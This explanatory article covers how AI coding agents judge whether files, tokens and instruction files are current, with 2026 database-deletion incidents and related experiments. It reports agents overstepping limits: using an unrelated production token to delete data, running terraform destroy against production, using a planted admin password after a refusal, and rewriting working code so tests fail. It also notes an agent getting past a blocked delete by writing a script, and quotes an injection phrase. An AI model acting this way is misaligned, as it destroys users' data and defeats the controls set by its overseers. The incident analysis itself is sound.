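# How AI agents should check that files and records are current and trustworthy before acting on them

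## What does it mean for a file to be current and its origin known?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing the next command. Companies use agents to write software, run servers and manage databases. Much of the information an agent uses comes from artifacts, which are stored items left by a person or another agent, such as configuration files, backups, wiki pages, notes from an earlier session and passwords. An artifact can be out of date, come from an unknown source, or describe a different system from the one the agent is about to change. An agent that acts on such an artifact can delete things that nobody can recover.

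### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out, so other software has to supply those abilities. Engineers call that software the harness, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) borrows the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a set of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

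*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list a folder's contents. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns no more tool calls.

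A prompt can't be longer than the model's context window, the limit on how much text the model can handle at once. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the window holds the conversation, file contents, command output, the agent's saved notes and an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. When the window fills, the harness replaces older text with a summary, which can lose details.

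An agent knows a live system only through the text that the harness puts in front of the model. A reply from the running database and a line from a three-year-old wiki page arrive in the same form. The text can also go out of date while it is in the model's context. An agent that listed the servers at ten o'clock still has that list at eleven, even if a colleague has removed a server in between. Claude Code handles a small part of this problem by adding a note when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. Changes in a remote database are harder to detect because the harness would have to query it again. Gertler and colleagues observe that stale context can mislead an agent whose procedures are entirely correct, so better instructions do not solve the problem either.

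### Four questions about an artifact

Suppose a bookshop keeps records of 5,000 customers in a live database, and its developers keep a separate test database with forty invented customers. The owner asks an agent to delete every account from the live database that does not appear on the customer list. The agent finds a file called customers.csv in the project folder. Before using it, the agent needs to know which database the file describes, whether it still matches that database, who made it and for what purpose, and whether anyone has altered it since.

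Suppose the owner exported the file from the live database in March, and 200 people have opened accounts since then. The owner remembers making the file, nobody has changed it, and it describes the right database. But it is stale, meaning that it was correct when written and no longer matches the database, so an agent relying on it would delete the 200 newest customers.

A colleague might export a customer list from the live database this morning to send out a newsletter, leaving out everyone who had declined to receive one. Every line would be accurate, but the list would be complete only for that purpose. An agent that took it for the full customer list would delete every customer who had declined.

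An altered file can be more up to date than the original. If a clerk had typed the 200 missing names into the March export, the file would match the live database again, but a check for tampering would reject it and pass the untouched version.

Finally, the file might be this morning's export of the test database, which a developer made for the same kind of clean-up. It is unaltered and accurate about all forty of its customers, but it describes the wrong system. If the agent used it on the live database, the shop would lose all 5,000 accounts. A file's age alone doesn't show whether it is right to use. The March export would still be accurate in December if nobody had joined or left since.

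Computer security has long had separate terms for some of this. The *data integrity* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term to mean that nobody has altered the data without authorization. A note from an industrial security standard, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* entry, adds that the term covers whether the values stay constant, not what they represent or whether their source is trustworthy. Provenance covers the origin. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), written for the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to judge its quality or reliability. For an agent, the provenance record should also include the file's purpose, as the newsletter file shows.

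A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute. It can establish who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the file is current. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, notes that data whose origin has passed such a check "may have originated at any time in the past". Even if the owner had validly signed the March export, the 200 new customers would be just as exposed.

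Staleness is hard to see because a file can become stale without changing. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) defines staleness precisely for agents' stored memories, each of which links to the record it came from. When a newer record replaces that record and withdraws what it stated, the link is still correct but the memory is stale. Under this definition, staleness depends on both the memory's content and the current record, so an agent cannot detect it by inspecting the memory alone.

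*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) points out that stale information, unlike missing information, gives no sign that anything is wrong. If a file that a program needs is missing, the program stops with an error. If one value in a lookup table changes, everything still compiles, but any earlier finding that relied on the old value is now false. The paper also found that a whole file is often too coarse a unit to check. In its generated test projects, each with 96 behaviors, an update affected about 17, but a rule that distrusted everything connected to a changed file flagged about 88. The question of whether a file is current is therefore usually about a particular line in it.

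Sometimes nobody can tell whether a file is current. Hsu and colleagues use a separate outcome, "unprovable", when something has changed and its new content cannot be accessed, because having only "affected" and "unaffected" would force a guess. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed design for networks of agents, has a similar rule that unknown freshness must never count as up to date. If an event counter stops rising, there may have been no new events, or the updates may have stopped arriving.

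A record's contents may not show whether it is current or where it came from. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested this on small computer networks. Agents changed router settings, and a program then gathered readings from the routers to decide whether the change had worked. The researchers planted one fault in each of 27 cases, nine for each of three types: readings from the wrong router, a substituted record, and old readings kept after the network had broken. A check of the readings' contents alone accepted all 27. Fixed rules that compared each record's source, identity and time of collection rejected all 27 and accepted the nine cases without faults.

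The failure of the content-only check is more informative than the rules' perfect score, because the researchers had built the rules to catch those faults. In 18 of the 27 cases the network was working, so the check reached a true conclusion from worthless evidence, and nothing would have gone wrong that day. In the nine stale cases the network was down, so the conclusion was false. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues left the defect visible in the text, for instance as an outdated snapshot, and two language models acting as reviewers still accepted all 24 altered sets.

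### Terraform and its state file

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and databases in text files and letting a program build them. HashiCorp's Terraform, a widely used tool for this, depends unusually heavily on a stored record.

In Terraform, people write the configuration, and each block in it declares that an object should exist. Terraform writes the state file, which records the real object that belongs to each block. For example, the block named "foo" might correspond to the server with the identifier i-abcd1234. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform cannot get this mapping just by looking at the cloud account. Early prototypes had no state file and relied on tags attached to the cloud objects, which failed because many objects and some cloud providers do not support tags.

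The command `terraform plan` works in three steps, which HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* sets out. It asks the cloud provider for the present condition of the objects it already has on record, a step called refreshing. It compares the configuration with the result. Then it proposes changes, without making any. The rule behind the proposals, given in HashiCorp's *Resource Behavior*, is short:

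- Terraform creates what the configuration declares and the state file does not list.
- It destroys what the state file lists and the configuration no longer declares.
- It updates objects whose settings differ, or destroys and rebuilds them where the provider allows no change in place.

`terraform apply` makes a fresh plan, shows it to the user, asks for confirmation and carries it out. A user can instead tell it to skip the confirmation, or give it a plan saved earlier. A saved plan can also go stale. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* notes that Terraform can carry out such a plan even if the real infrastructure has changed in the minutes since it was saved.

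The refresh checks only the objects in the state file, so if a server is running but missing from that file, Terraform proposes to create it. In *How to reinitiated local state when the infra is not changed?*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, d6u describes losing the state file for a Google Cloud project that contained a server cluster and a store for software images. `terraform plan` proposed to create both. A refresh on its own reported that the infrastructure still matched the configuration, but this meant little because the state file contained nothing to compare. `apply` then failed because the objects already existed. On a platform that allows duplicates, it would have built a second set. Someone replied that without the state data Terraform "must assume the resources need to be created", and that the only remedy was to import the existing objects into the state one by one.

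A file can be out of date even if it never went missing. In a HashiCorp support case, a run failed partway through deleting and recreating an object, and Terraform never uploaded the final state file, so the record omitted an object that existed.

`terraform destroy` has the opposite dependence. It removes every object that the state file ties to the current working folder, so the file's contents determine what is destroyed. HashiCorp describes the command as equivalent to deleting every block from the configuration and then running `apply`. Suppose an agent intends to remove some duplicate test servers, but someone has put the production system's state file in the folder. Refreshing the file would not protect the production servers, because they exist just as the file records. The file is current but describes the wrong system. Terraform keeps identifiers and version numbers in its state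 files that catch some mix-ups of this kind, but `destroy` cannot check which system the agent intended.

The file can also be out of date if the user switches refreshing off. Larger users often do this because querying each object takes hundreds of milliseconds and providers limit the number of requests. In that case, HashiCorp states, "the cached state is treated as the record of truth".

### When a stale file does harm

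Reading the March customer list does no damage, but deleting accounts based on it can, and how much depends on whether anyone can undo the deletion. A consequential action is one that is hard or impossible to undo. Anthropic makes this distinction for Claude Code. The harness copies each file before the model edits it, so a user can reverse the edit, but it can't do the same for actions on databases, outside services or deployments.

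Whether an action is consequential depends on more than the command. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* recommends `destroy` for removing temporary development systems, where it is routine, but running it on a production database with no separate backup can't be undone. Some steps that look harmless, such as writing a status report, are consequential too. Zhang and colleagues point out that when an agent reports a network change as complete, the report may trigger a transfer of live traffic or the removal of a fallback route.

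Two of the designs build this difference into their rules. *OpenAgenet* allows software to display an old snapshot if it also shows the snapshot's time, source and degraded status, but requires fresh evidence before any action that depends on permissions or service availability. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) tracks trust and freshness on separate scales, and allows untrusted material such as chat logs to be used for forming a hypothesis, but requires an independent check before it is used to make a change.

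An agent that re-verified everything it read would get little done, so it is sensible to skip some checks. But stale information can then end up in a file that looks current. If an agent reads the March export and writes "the shop has 4,800 customers" in its notes, the notes will have today's date even though the count is from March. Another agent may rely on those notes next week to delete accounts, without any sign from the date that the count is old.

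## What went wrong when agents acted on files they found?

In 2026 coding agents deleted the live databases of a course platform, a car-rental software company and a personal website. That year an Amazon engineer also followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an old wiki page. People or companies involved in each of the four incidents have described it publicly. In each one, somebody skipped at least one of the four questions about an artifact: which system it describes, whether it is current, who made it and why, and whether anyone has altered it.

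### DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, hosted the course platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and managed it with Terraform. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code to move a second project's website to AWS. He described what happened in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, and later in the Rootly interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

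Claude Code advised Grigorev to give the new site its own Terraform project. He added it to the existing one instead, to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month on shared network equipment. He was working on a new laptop, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. He had assumed the file was in S3, AWS's file storage, where any of his computers could use it.

Without the state file, Terraform generated a plan to build everything again, with about a hundred new resources where Grigorev expected five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it had started applying the plan before he could object. He stopped it, but by then Terraform had created some duplicates.

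Grigorev asked the agent to query AWS directly, work out which resources were new and delete only those. By his later account, he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive to the laptop. He pointed the agent to the archive to compare the new resources with the old ones.

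The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the archived state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice. Later the agent wrote that it could not finish the job with its current approach and would run `terraform destroy`. It said that since Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform "would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI", the command-line tool it had been using. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead.

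The agent's reasoning would have been correct before the swap, when the state file on the laptop came from that evening's interrupted run and `destroy` would have removed what that run had created. But the new file listed the course platform, so `destroy` removed its database, private network, load balancers, gateway server and the cluster that ran the site. AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database. The platform had held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

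The mistake was to use the file as a list of the duplicates. It correctly listed the production system, which is why `destroy` deleted so much of it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent incidents by cause and puts this one under "wrong target". Several accounts describe the file as old, including the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* ("outdated") and *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) ("stale"). The file was older than the one it replaced, but neither of Grigorev's accounts mentions anything in production that it got wrong.

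A check for whether the file was out of date could therefore have missed the problem. Comparing the file with AWS would have shown that every resource it listed still existed, as it would for any production state file in the wrong folder. The file's date might have looked suspicious, but it would have looked just as suspicious if Grigorev had wanted to use the file for its proper purpose, managing production. Neither account mentions a warning from Terraform's own identifiers.

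The agent had already drawn up a list of duplicates from AWS itself, but it then chose a command that ignores any such list and takes its targets from the state file. Comparing the list with the state file would have revealed a production database that was not on the list of things to delete. Terraform usually asks for confirmation, but according to the timeline in the alexeyondata post, the command ran with automatic approval.

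Grigorev expected to restore that morning's 2 a.m. backup. AWS's event log showed that it had existed, but he could not open it. Around midnight he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and an engineer replied within 40 minutes. AWS had kept a copy that did not appear in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

He then moved the state file to S3, switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and set up backups that Terraform does not manage. A nightly job now restores the latest backup into a fresh database and runs a query on it to check that the backup works. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. In the Rootly interview he added that the new site has its own Terraform project after all. He decided against separate cloud accounts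 for testing and production, and against a formal approval pipeline, because they would be too much work for one person. Most of these measures make a deletion harder to carry out or easier to undo. Only reading the plan would show him, before anything happened, that a command was aimed at the wrong system.

### Prisma and Supabase

Prisma is a tool that lets programmers describe a database's tables in code. Each change to the tables becomes a migration, a file of commands that makes the change, and a project keeps these files in a folder. Before version 8, Prisma planned a new migration by replaying the whole folder in a disposable "shadow database" and examining the result. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's own blog, explains that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Some hosting companies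 don't let Prisma create this database, so the user has to supply the address of one. Prisma warns in its documentation against entering the real database's address there.

On 28 July 2026 an agent wiped the live database of a personal website. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the database, which Supabase hosted, and had let it run commands and repair the tables. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* preserves the opening of the developer's Reddit post, which reports that Claude Code wiped the entire database "within 10 mins" of a first try. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), reports that the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the production address as the shadow database. Prisma then emptied production and rebuilt the tables from the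 project's migrations folder.

Because of the wrong address, all 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The migrations folder was also out of date. It had no record of two tables, BlogPost and ApiKey, so those disappeared altogether. An up-to-date folder would have restored all 22 tables, but they would still have been empty.

Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. The agent may instead not have considered the environment at all, and used the address it had because the command required one. Either way, it ran the command without checking which database the address led to. Looking at the tables would have shown real users and their reviews, a sign that the database should not be emptied. The agent then stopped, reported the loss and said it was at fault. The developer recovered much of the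 content from backups and other sources and had to rebuild the rest.

Madden calls losses like this "tool failures" and argues that database tools have always relied on users to know what they are doing. Prisma 8 has no shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the tables, without connecting to any database, so nobody can repeat this particular accident with it. It also stores a marker in each database recording the version of its structure, and refuses any migration that starts from a different version. Madden writes that this stops a migration sent to the wrong address. But if a test database and a production database have the same structure, the marker matches in both and the migration runs.

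### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The next day, the company's founder described what happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent came across a credential that did not match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. For that it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single deletion request. In nine seconds, the request erased the production database and its backups, which were both stored on that volume.

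The agent had not established which system the volume belonged to or asked who made the token and for what purpose. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. It was genuine and still worked, so testing it would not have revealed a problem. The bookshop's newsletter list was similarly accurate but the wrong list to delete from.

When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes this "confession" at length. The confession is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model explaining an earlier action writes something plausible from the text in its context, which need not match what caused the action. The command log can confirm that the agent made no check, but not why it acted as it did.

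Kaya and colleagues found similar behavior in an experiment. They gave small open models tasks on databases where the models had limited rights, and planted an administrator's password in an ordinary table. Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. Most of the models that read the password had first run into a refusal. These models are far smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates are weak evidence about Cursor, but the sequence is the same as at PocketOS, where an agent met an obstacle, found a credential and used it without checking what it was for.

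When Crane wrote, the newest backup he could use was three months old. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since restored all the data from separate offsite backups, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The heise online article predates the recovery and describes the company as working with large gaps in its data, so an agent that looked up the incident there would get the outcome wrong.

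Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access can be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one that works only within a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it the broadest access. A token limited to staging could not have affected a production volume.

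Railway also changed its deletion rule. A customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee told the customer that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that only deletions through the website had a 48-hour recovery period. Railway now applies that period to both, but only when a whole volume is deleted. In another thread there, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for help after losing data inside a database that was still running, as the Supabase developer had. Someone replied that this was very different from the deleted volume at PocketOS.

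### Amazon's shopping site

At Amazon, a person rather than an AI agent took the harmful step. The company's shopping site had several outages within about a week in early March 2026, none of which involved AWS. In a public reply to the *Financial Times*, Amazon said one of them began when an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

Of the four incidents, this is the clearest case of outdated information. The page had presumably been right once, but nobody asked whether it still was. The tool may have made that harder to ask, because an answer drawn from an old page, like new notes copied from an old file, doesn't show the page's age unless the tool cites it.

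AI's role in the other outages is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents over several months, but that the phrase disappeared before the meeting where the document was to be discussed. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages. It also calls the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems let one engineer's mistake spread too far. That explains the scale of the mistake, but the engineer made it because of the wiki page.

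Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites press reports that Amazon lost 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. Amazon has not linked the wiki incident to either date, so neither figure measures the losses caused by the stale page. The company updated its internal guidance afterwards. The same press reports describe 90 days of stricter reviews, more documentation and extra approvals for about 335 important systems, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Stricter review would help with a stale page only if the reviewer checked its advice against a source other than the same wiki.

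### Was the agent at fault?

Grigorev blames himself, Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and Madden blames the tools. All three could be right, because each accident required several things to go wrong at once, but their explanations lead to different fixes.

The best evidence on the agent's part in these failures comes from Wang and colleagues, who rebuild reported incidents offline, once with the hazard that the report blames and once without it but otherwise identical. One replication is based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The agent under test has to fix a bug in a project whose automated tests share a database with the live site. The project's README mentions the sharing, but an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 production records. Current models did this in about half the sessions. When the tests used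 a temporary database, all 15 sessions left the records intact.

Across ten replications of wrong-target incidents, five current models caused harm in 17% to 21% of sessions with the hazard and in none without it. Wang and colleagues also tried adding a warning after each tool output. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while harm stayed between 83% and 98% across the models when a note of the same length covered other matters. Most of the harm also remained when the note stated the hazard without its consequence. An agent can read that the tests use the production database and still run them, so a check has to connect what the agent has found with what the next command will do.

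Grigorev puts more weight on permissions. He told Rootly that an agent should have no route to production, and that filtering particular commands is a poor substitute. He had seen a post about Codex in which a rule blocked the agent's delete command, so it wrote a Python script to do the same thing. Limited access would have been enough at PocketOS, where a staging task didn't need access to production. It helps less when the agent's job includes deleting things. Kaya and colleagues found that the restricted accounts recommended by database vendors barely reduced the loss of original records on four of the eight systems they tested, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. Those accounts can't drop a table, but they can still delete rows, and the database can't check whether those are the rows the user meant.

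Backups reduce the damage from a mistake more than its likelihood. AWS and Railway both deleted the customer's backups along with the data, and both customers recovered their data from copies they hadn't known about. Grigorev admits that he had never fully tested a restore. He had also assumed without checking that his state file was in S3, which was the same kind of mistake his agent later made.

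Requiring a person to approve every destructive command is not enough. Grigorev saw `terraform destroy` coming and let it run because he was picturing the state file that had been in the folder earlier. The agent's reason for running the command made sense for that file, but not for the one that had replaced it. Approval would have helped if he had been looking at the list of resources that the command was going to remove. At Amazon, the tool's advice also went through an engineer before it affected the site.

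### How often does this happen?

Neither these four incidents nor larger collections can show how often agents fail. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 public disclosures about AI agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They warn against using the disclosures to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agent runs went well and the sources are not a random sample. Of the 336 records where a generative AI system took the action, 24% involved real harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises that figure to 40%. The percentage depends on who publishes disclosures, and researchers who demonstrate attacks publish many of them.

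Wang and colleagues counted 72 incidents with real-world harm. In 62 of them there was no attacker, and a wrong target was the most common cause, with 23 cases, so the DataTalks.Club pattern is common among reported accidents. The reports are surely skewed, though, because people write about deleted databases but seldom about an agent that read an old page and gave a slightly wrong answer. Incidents like Amazon's are therefore probably much more common than the catalogs suggest. The number of incidents that met the researchers' criteria rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, but wider use of agents or more diligent reporting could explain the increase.

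The reports also contain errors. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records after checking them against better sources. In one case, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. One of the AI Incident Database's three reports on the Supabase wipe dates it to early August, although Antipov and Madden had both written about it by 30 July.

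The replications give rates of harm, but only for sessions in which the researchers had planted a hazard. Estimating how often agents cause such harm in ordinary work would also require knowing how often working folders contain a misleading state file or a token with too many permissions. Incident reports can't provide that figure because they cover only the folders where something went wrong.

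## Do coding agents follow instruction files that no longer match the code?

In one experiment, two coding agents followed outdated coding rules about nine times in ten, and one of them nearly always mentioned that the code did something else. Instruction files tell an agent how to build and test a project, where to find its parts and which conventions to follow. Agents load the file at the start of every session (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex), so an outdated line can mislead them in task after task. Researchers can count the errors in these files because developers publish thousands of them on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

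### How many instruction files are out of date?

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, randomly sampled 356 public repositories (projects' files and their change histories) with instruction files. They ran an existing checker, built for README files, that searches each instruction file for names of functions, files and other pieces of code that were in the project when someone first added the instruction file but have since disappeared. It flagged 82 repositories, or 23.0%. The median flagged repository had one such name, and 1.27% of all the names checked had disappeared. One researcher inspected 50 flagged names and found that 32 were real errors. The checker also misses any name that developers added to the instruction file later. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

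In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of specific files and folders in 3,346 projects. After correcting for their checker's mistakes, they estimated that 2.2% were wrong. Slightly more than half of the errors were there from the start, for instance because a file described folders that nobody ever built. When developers moved code and made a line stale, they or their agents fixed it 61% of the time, usually in the same commit (a saved set of changes). Lines that nobody fixed at that point tended to stay wrong.

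*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) gives a much higher figure for very popular repositories. Of 269 instruction files that mentioned paths, 71% contained at least one path that did not exist in the project. This is a share of files, not of individual mentions, and the missing paths include examples and folders that exist only after the software is built. Excluding the most likely false alarms lowers the figure to 61%.

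Small error rates add up when a task depends on several statements. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* gives the chance of relying on at least one bad statement as 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the share of bad statements and k is the number the agent uses. At the 2.2% error rate, the chance is about one in ten for five statements. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but 72% of Ghimire and Damian's projects had no missing paths. The risk is therefore lower than one in ten in most projects and higher in a few.

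Companies seem to revise these files rarely. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 441 company repositories over about 14 months. In the 196 repositories that had adopted AI configuration files, developers had committed 73.8% of the files once and never changed them. An unchanged file can still be right. In the popular repositories, files that had stayed the same through many code changes had no more broken paths than recently updated ones.

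The checkers look for names and paths, so their figures leave out stale coding conventions such as "use print() for progress messages", which give them nothing to search for. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes two other errors from busy projects. For 13 days after Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, a guidance file for agents still gave the version as 18. In Codex's own repository, for 24 days after someone deleted a document, AGENTS.md still included an instruction to update it.

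An instruction file can also contradict itself. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports 16 confirmed cases, including a file that gave two different folders for new components. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions, and advises users to review their files periodically or have Claude audit them. Agents choose much more predictably when an instruction contradicts the code.

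### What agents do when the file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as whether to report messages with `print` or with Python's logging library. The existing code consistently used one convention, and the instruction file prescribed the other. The feature requests did not mention conventions. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, the instruction file prescribed one convention in some projects and the opposite in others, so a model's general preference for logging, for example, could not explain the result.

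Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex, running GPT-6 Sol) each worked on every project twice, then twice more with an extra sentence in their instructions, for a total of 320 runs. Without the extra sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the stale file and 4.2% matched the code. The main exceptions were choices about money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

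Claude Code's final reply mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, while Codex mentioned it in only two of its 80. Even so, most of Claude Code's choices followed the file. One of its replies listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault.

In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. In one project, the instruction file called for plain text constants, so Codex removed an existing object called Column. The tests still needed Column and could no longer run. The code had worked before Codex changed it, and the feature request gave no reason for the change.

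### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu trace the problem to how people write instruction files. A team that writes "Use print() for progress messages" is phrasing a description of its code as a command. If the team later switches to logging, the description becomes false but still reads as a command.

The harness then passes the line to the model as an instruction. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message ahead of the task, with a note that "these instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, but without such a note. The existing code reaches the model only as tool output, after the agent opens a file.

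Companies train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt (the standing instructions from the agent's maker) and the user's instructions take priority over any text that a tool returns. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that settles conflicts by giving each instruction a level of authority. An early version, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, put tools at the bottom and required models to treat instructions inside tool output as information. The ranking protects against prompt injection, in which someone plants text such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file. But under the same ranking, a stale line about `print` counts as an instruction and outranks the current code, which counts only as information.

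If this account is right, agents will follow a stale file even after noticing that it conflicts with the code, but will follow the code if told to prefer it. Both predictions held. Codex followed the file slightly more often than Claude Code did, so agents don't need Claude Code's emphatic note to follow a stale file.

However, the experiment did not test the ranking on its own. That would have required delivering the same stale rule as tool output, or the code as an instruction. The agents may have preferred a rule stated in words to a pattern they had to infer from the code.

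An earlier experiment makes that alternative harder to dismiss. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a project with a written standard, STYLE.md, and working code that contradicted either four or all ten of its rules. Agents followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials, even when it required the worse practice. In that case, they calculated money with floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents.

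The tasks apparently included an instruction to reread STYLE.md. If so, the model received both the standard and the code through a file-reading tool, and the difference between instructions and tool output can't fully explain why the agents followed the standard over the code. The instruction to reread the standard may have given it more authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether that authority, the written form or the sequence in which the agents read the files made the difference.

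### A one-sentence remedy

Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. It tells the agent that when documentation and existing code disagree, it should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list each inconsistency in its final reply. The table shows the effect of this instruction. A run counted as a rewrite if the agent removed at least 20 lines from existing Python files.

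| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The user doesn't have to find the stale line first. Xu and Wu suggest that agent developers put the same rule in the system prompt, and that model developers train models to check descriptions of code against the code.

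Deleting the stale file may help less than the sentence does. Mohammadi and colleagues compared three versions of a project in which the existing code always used the better practice. Agents chose the better practice in 100% of decisions when a standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard required the worse practice. Deleting a stale standard is better than keeping it, but agents without one still ignored the code's example about two-thirds of the time. The sentence gives them a reason to look for that example. The two experiments used different projects and models, so the 33% and the 91.4% are not directly comparable.

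### When the instruction file is right

Xu and Wu designed all 40 of their projects so that the code was correct and the instruction file was outdated. In a real project, the file may contain a new rule that the developers haven't finished applying. For example, a team might write a rule to replace `print` with logging, then spend three months changing its modules. An agent that followed the existing code during those months would add more `print` statements for someone to remove.

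Besides file paths, Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) when they were written. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. Only four rules held at first and were broken later. Conflicts with this kind of rule therefore usually arose because the code had never complied, not because the rule had gone stale.

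One project's instruction file banned Material UI, a library of buttons, menus and other interface parts, and explained that the team was removing it. As the team removed it, the number of places where the code loaded the library fell from 132 when the rule was written to 74 by the end of the study. An agent with Xu and Wu's sentence in its instructions would find a file that banned the library and 74 places that used it. If the agent followed that sentence literally, it would use the library again.

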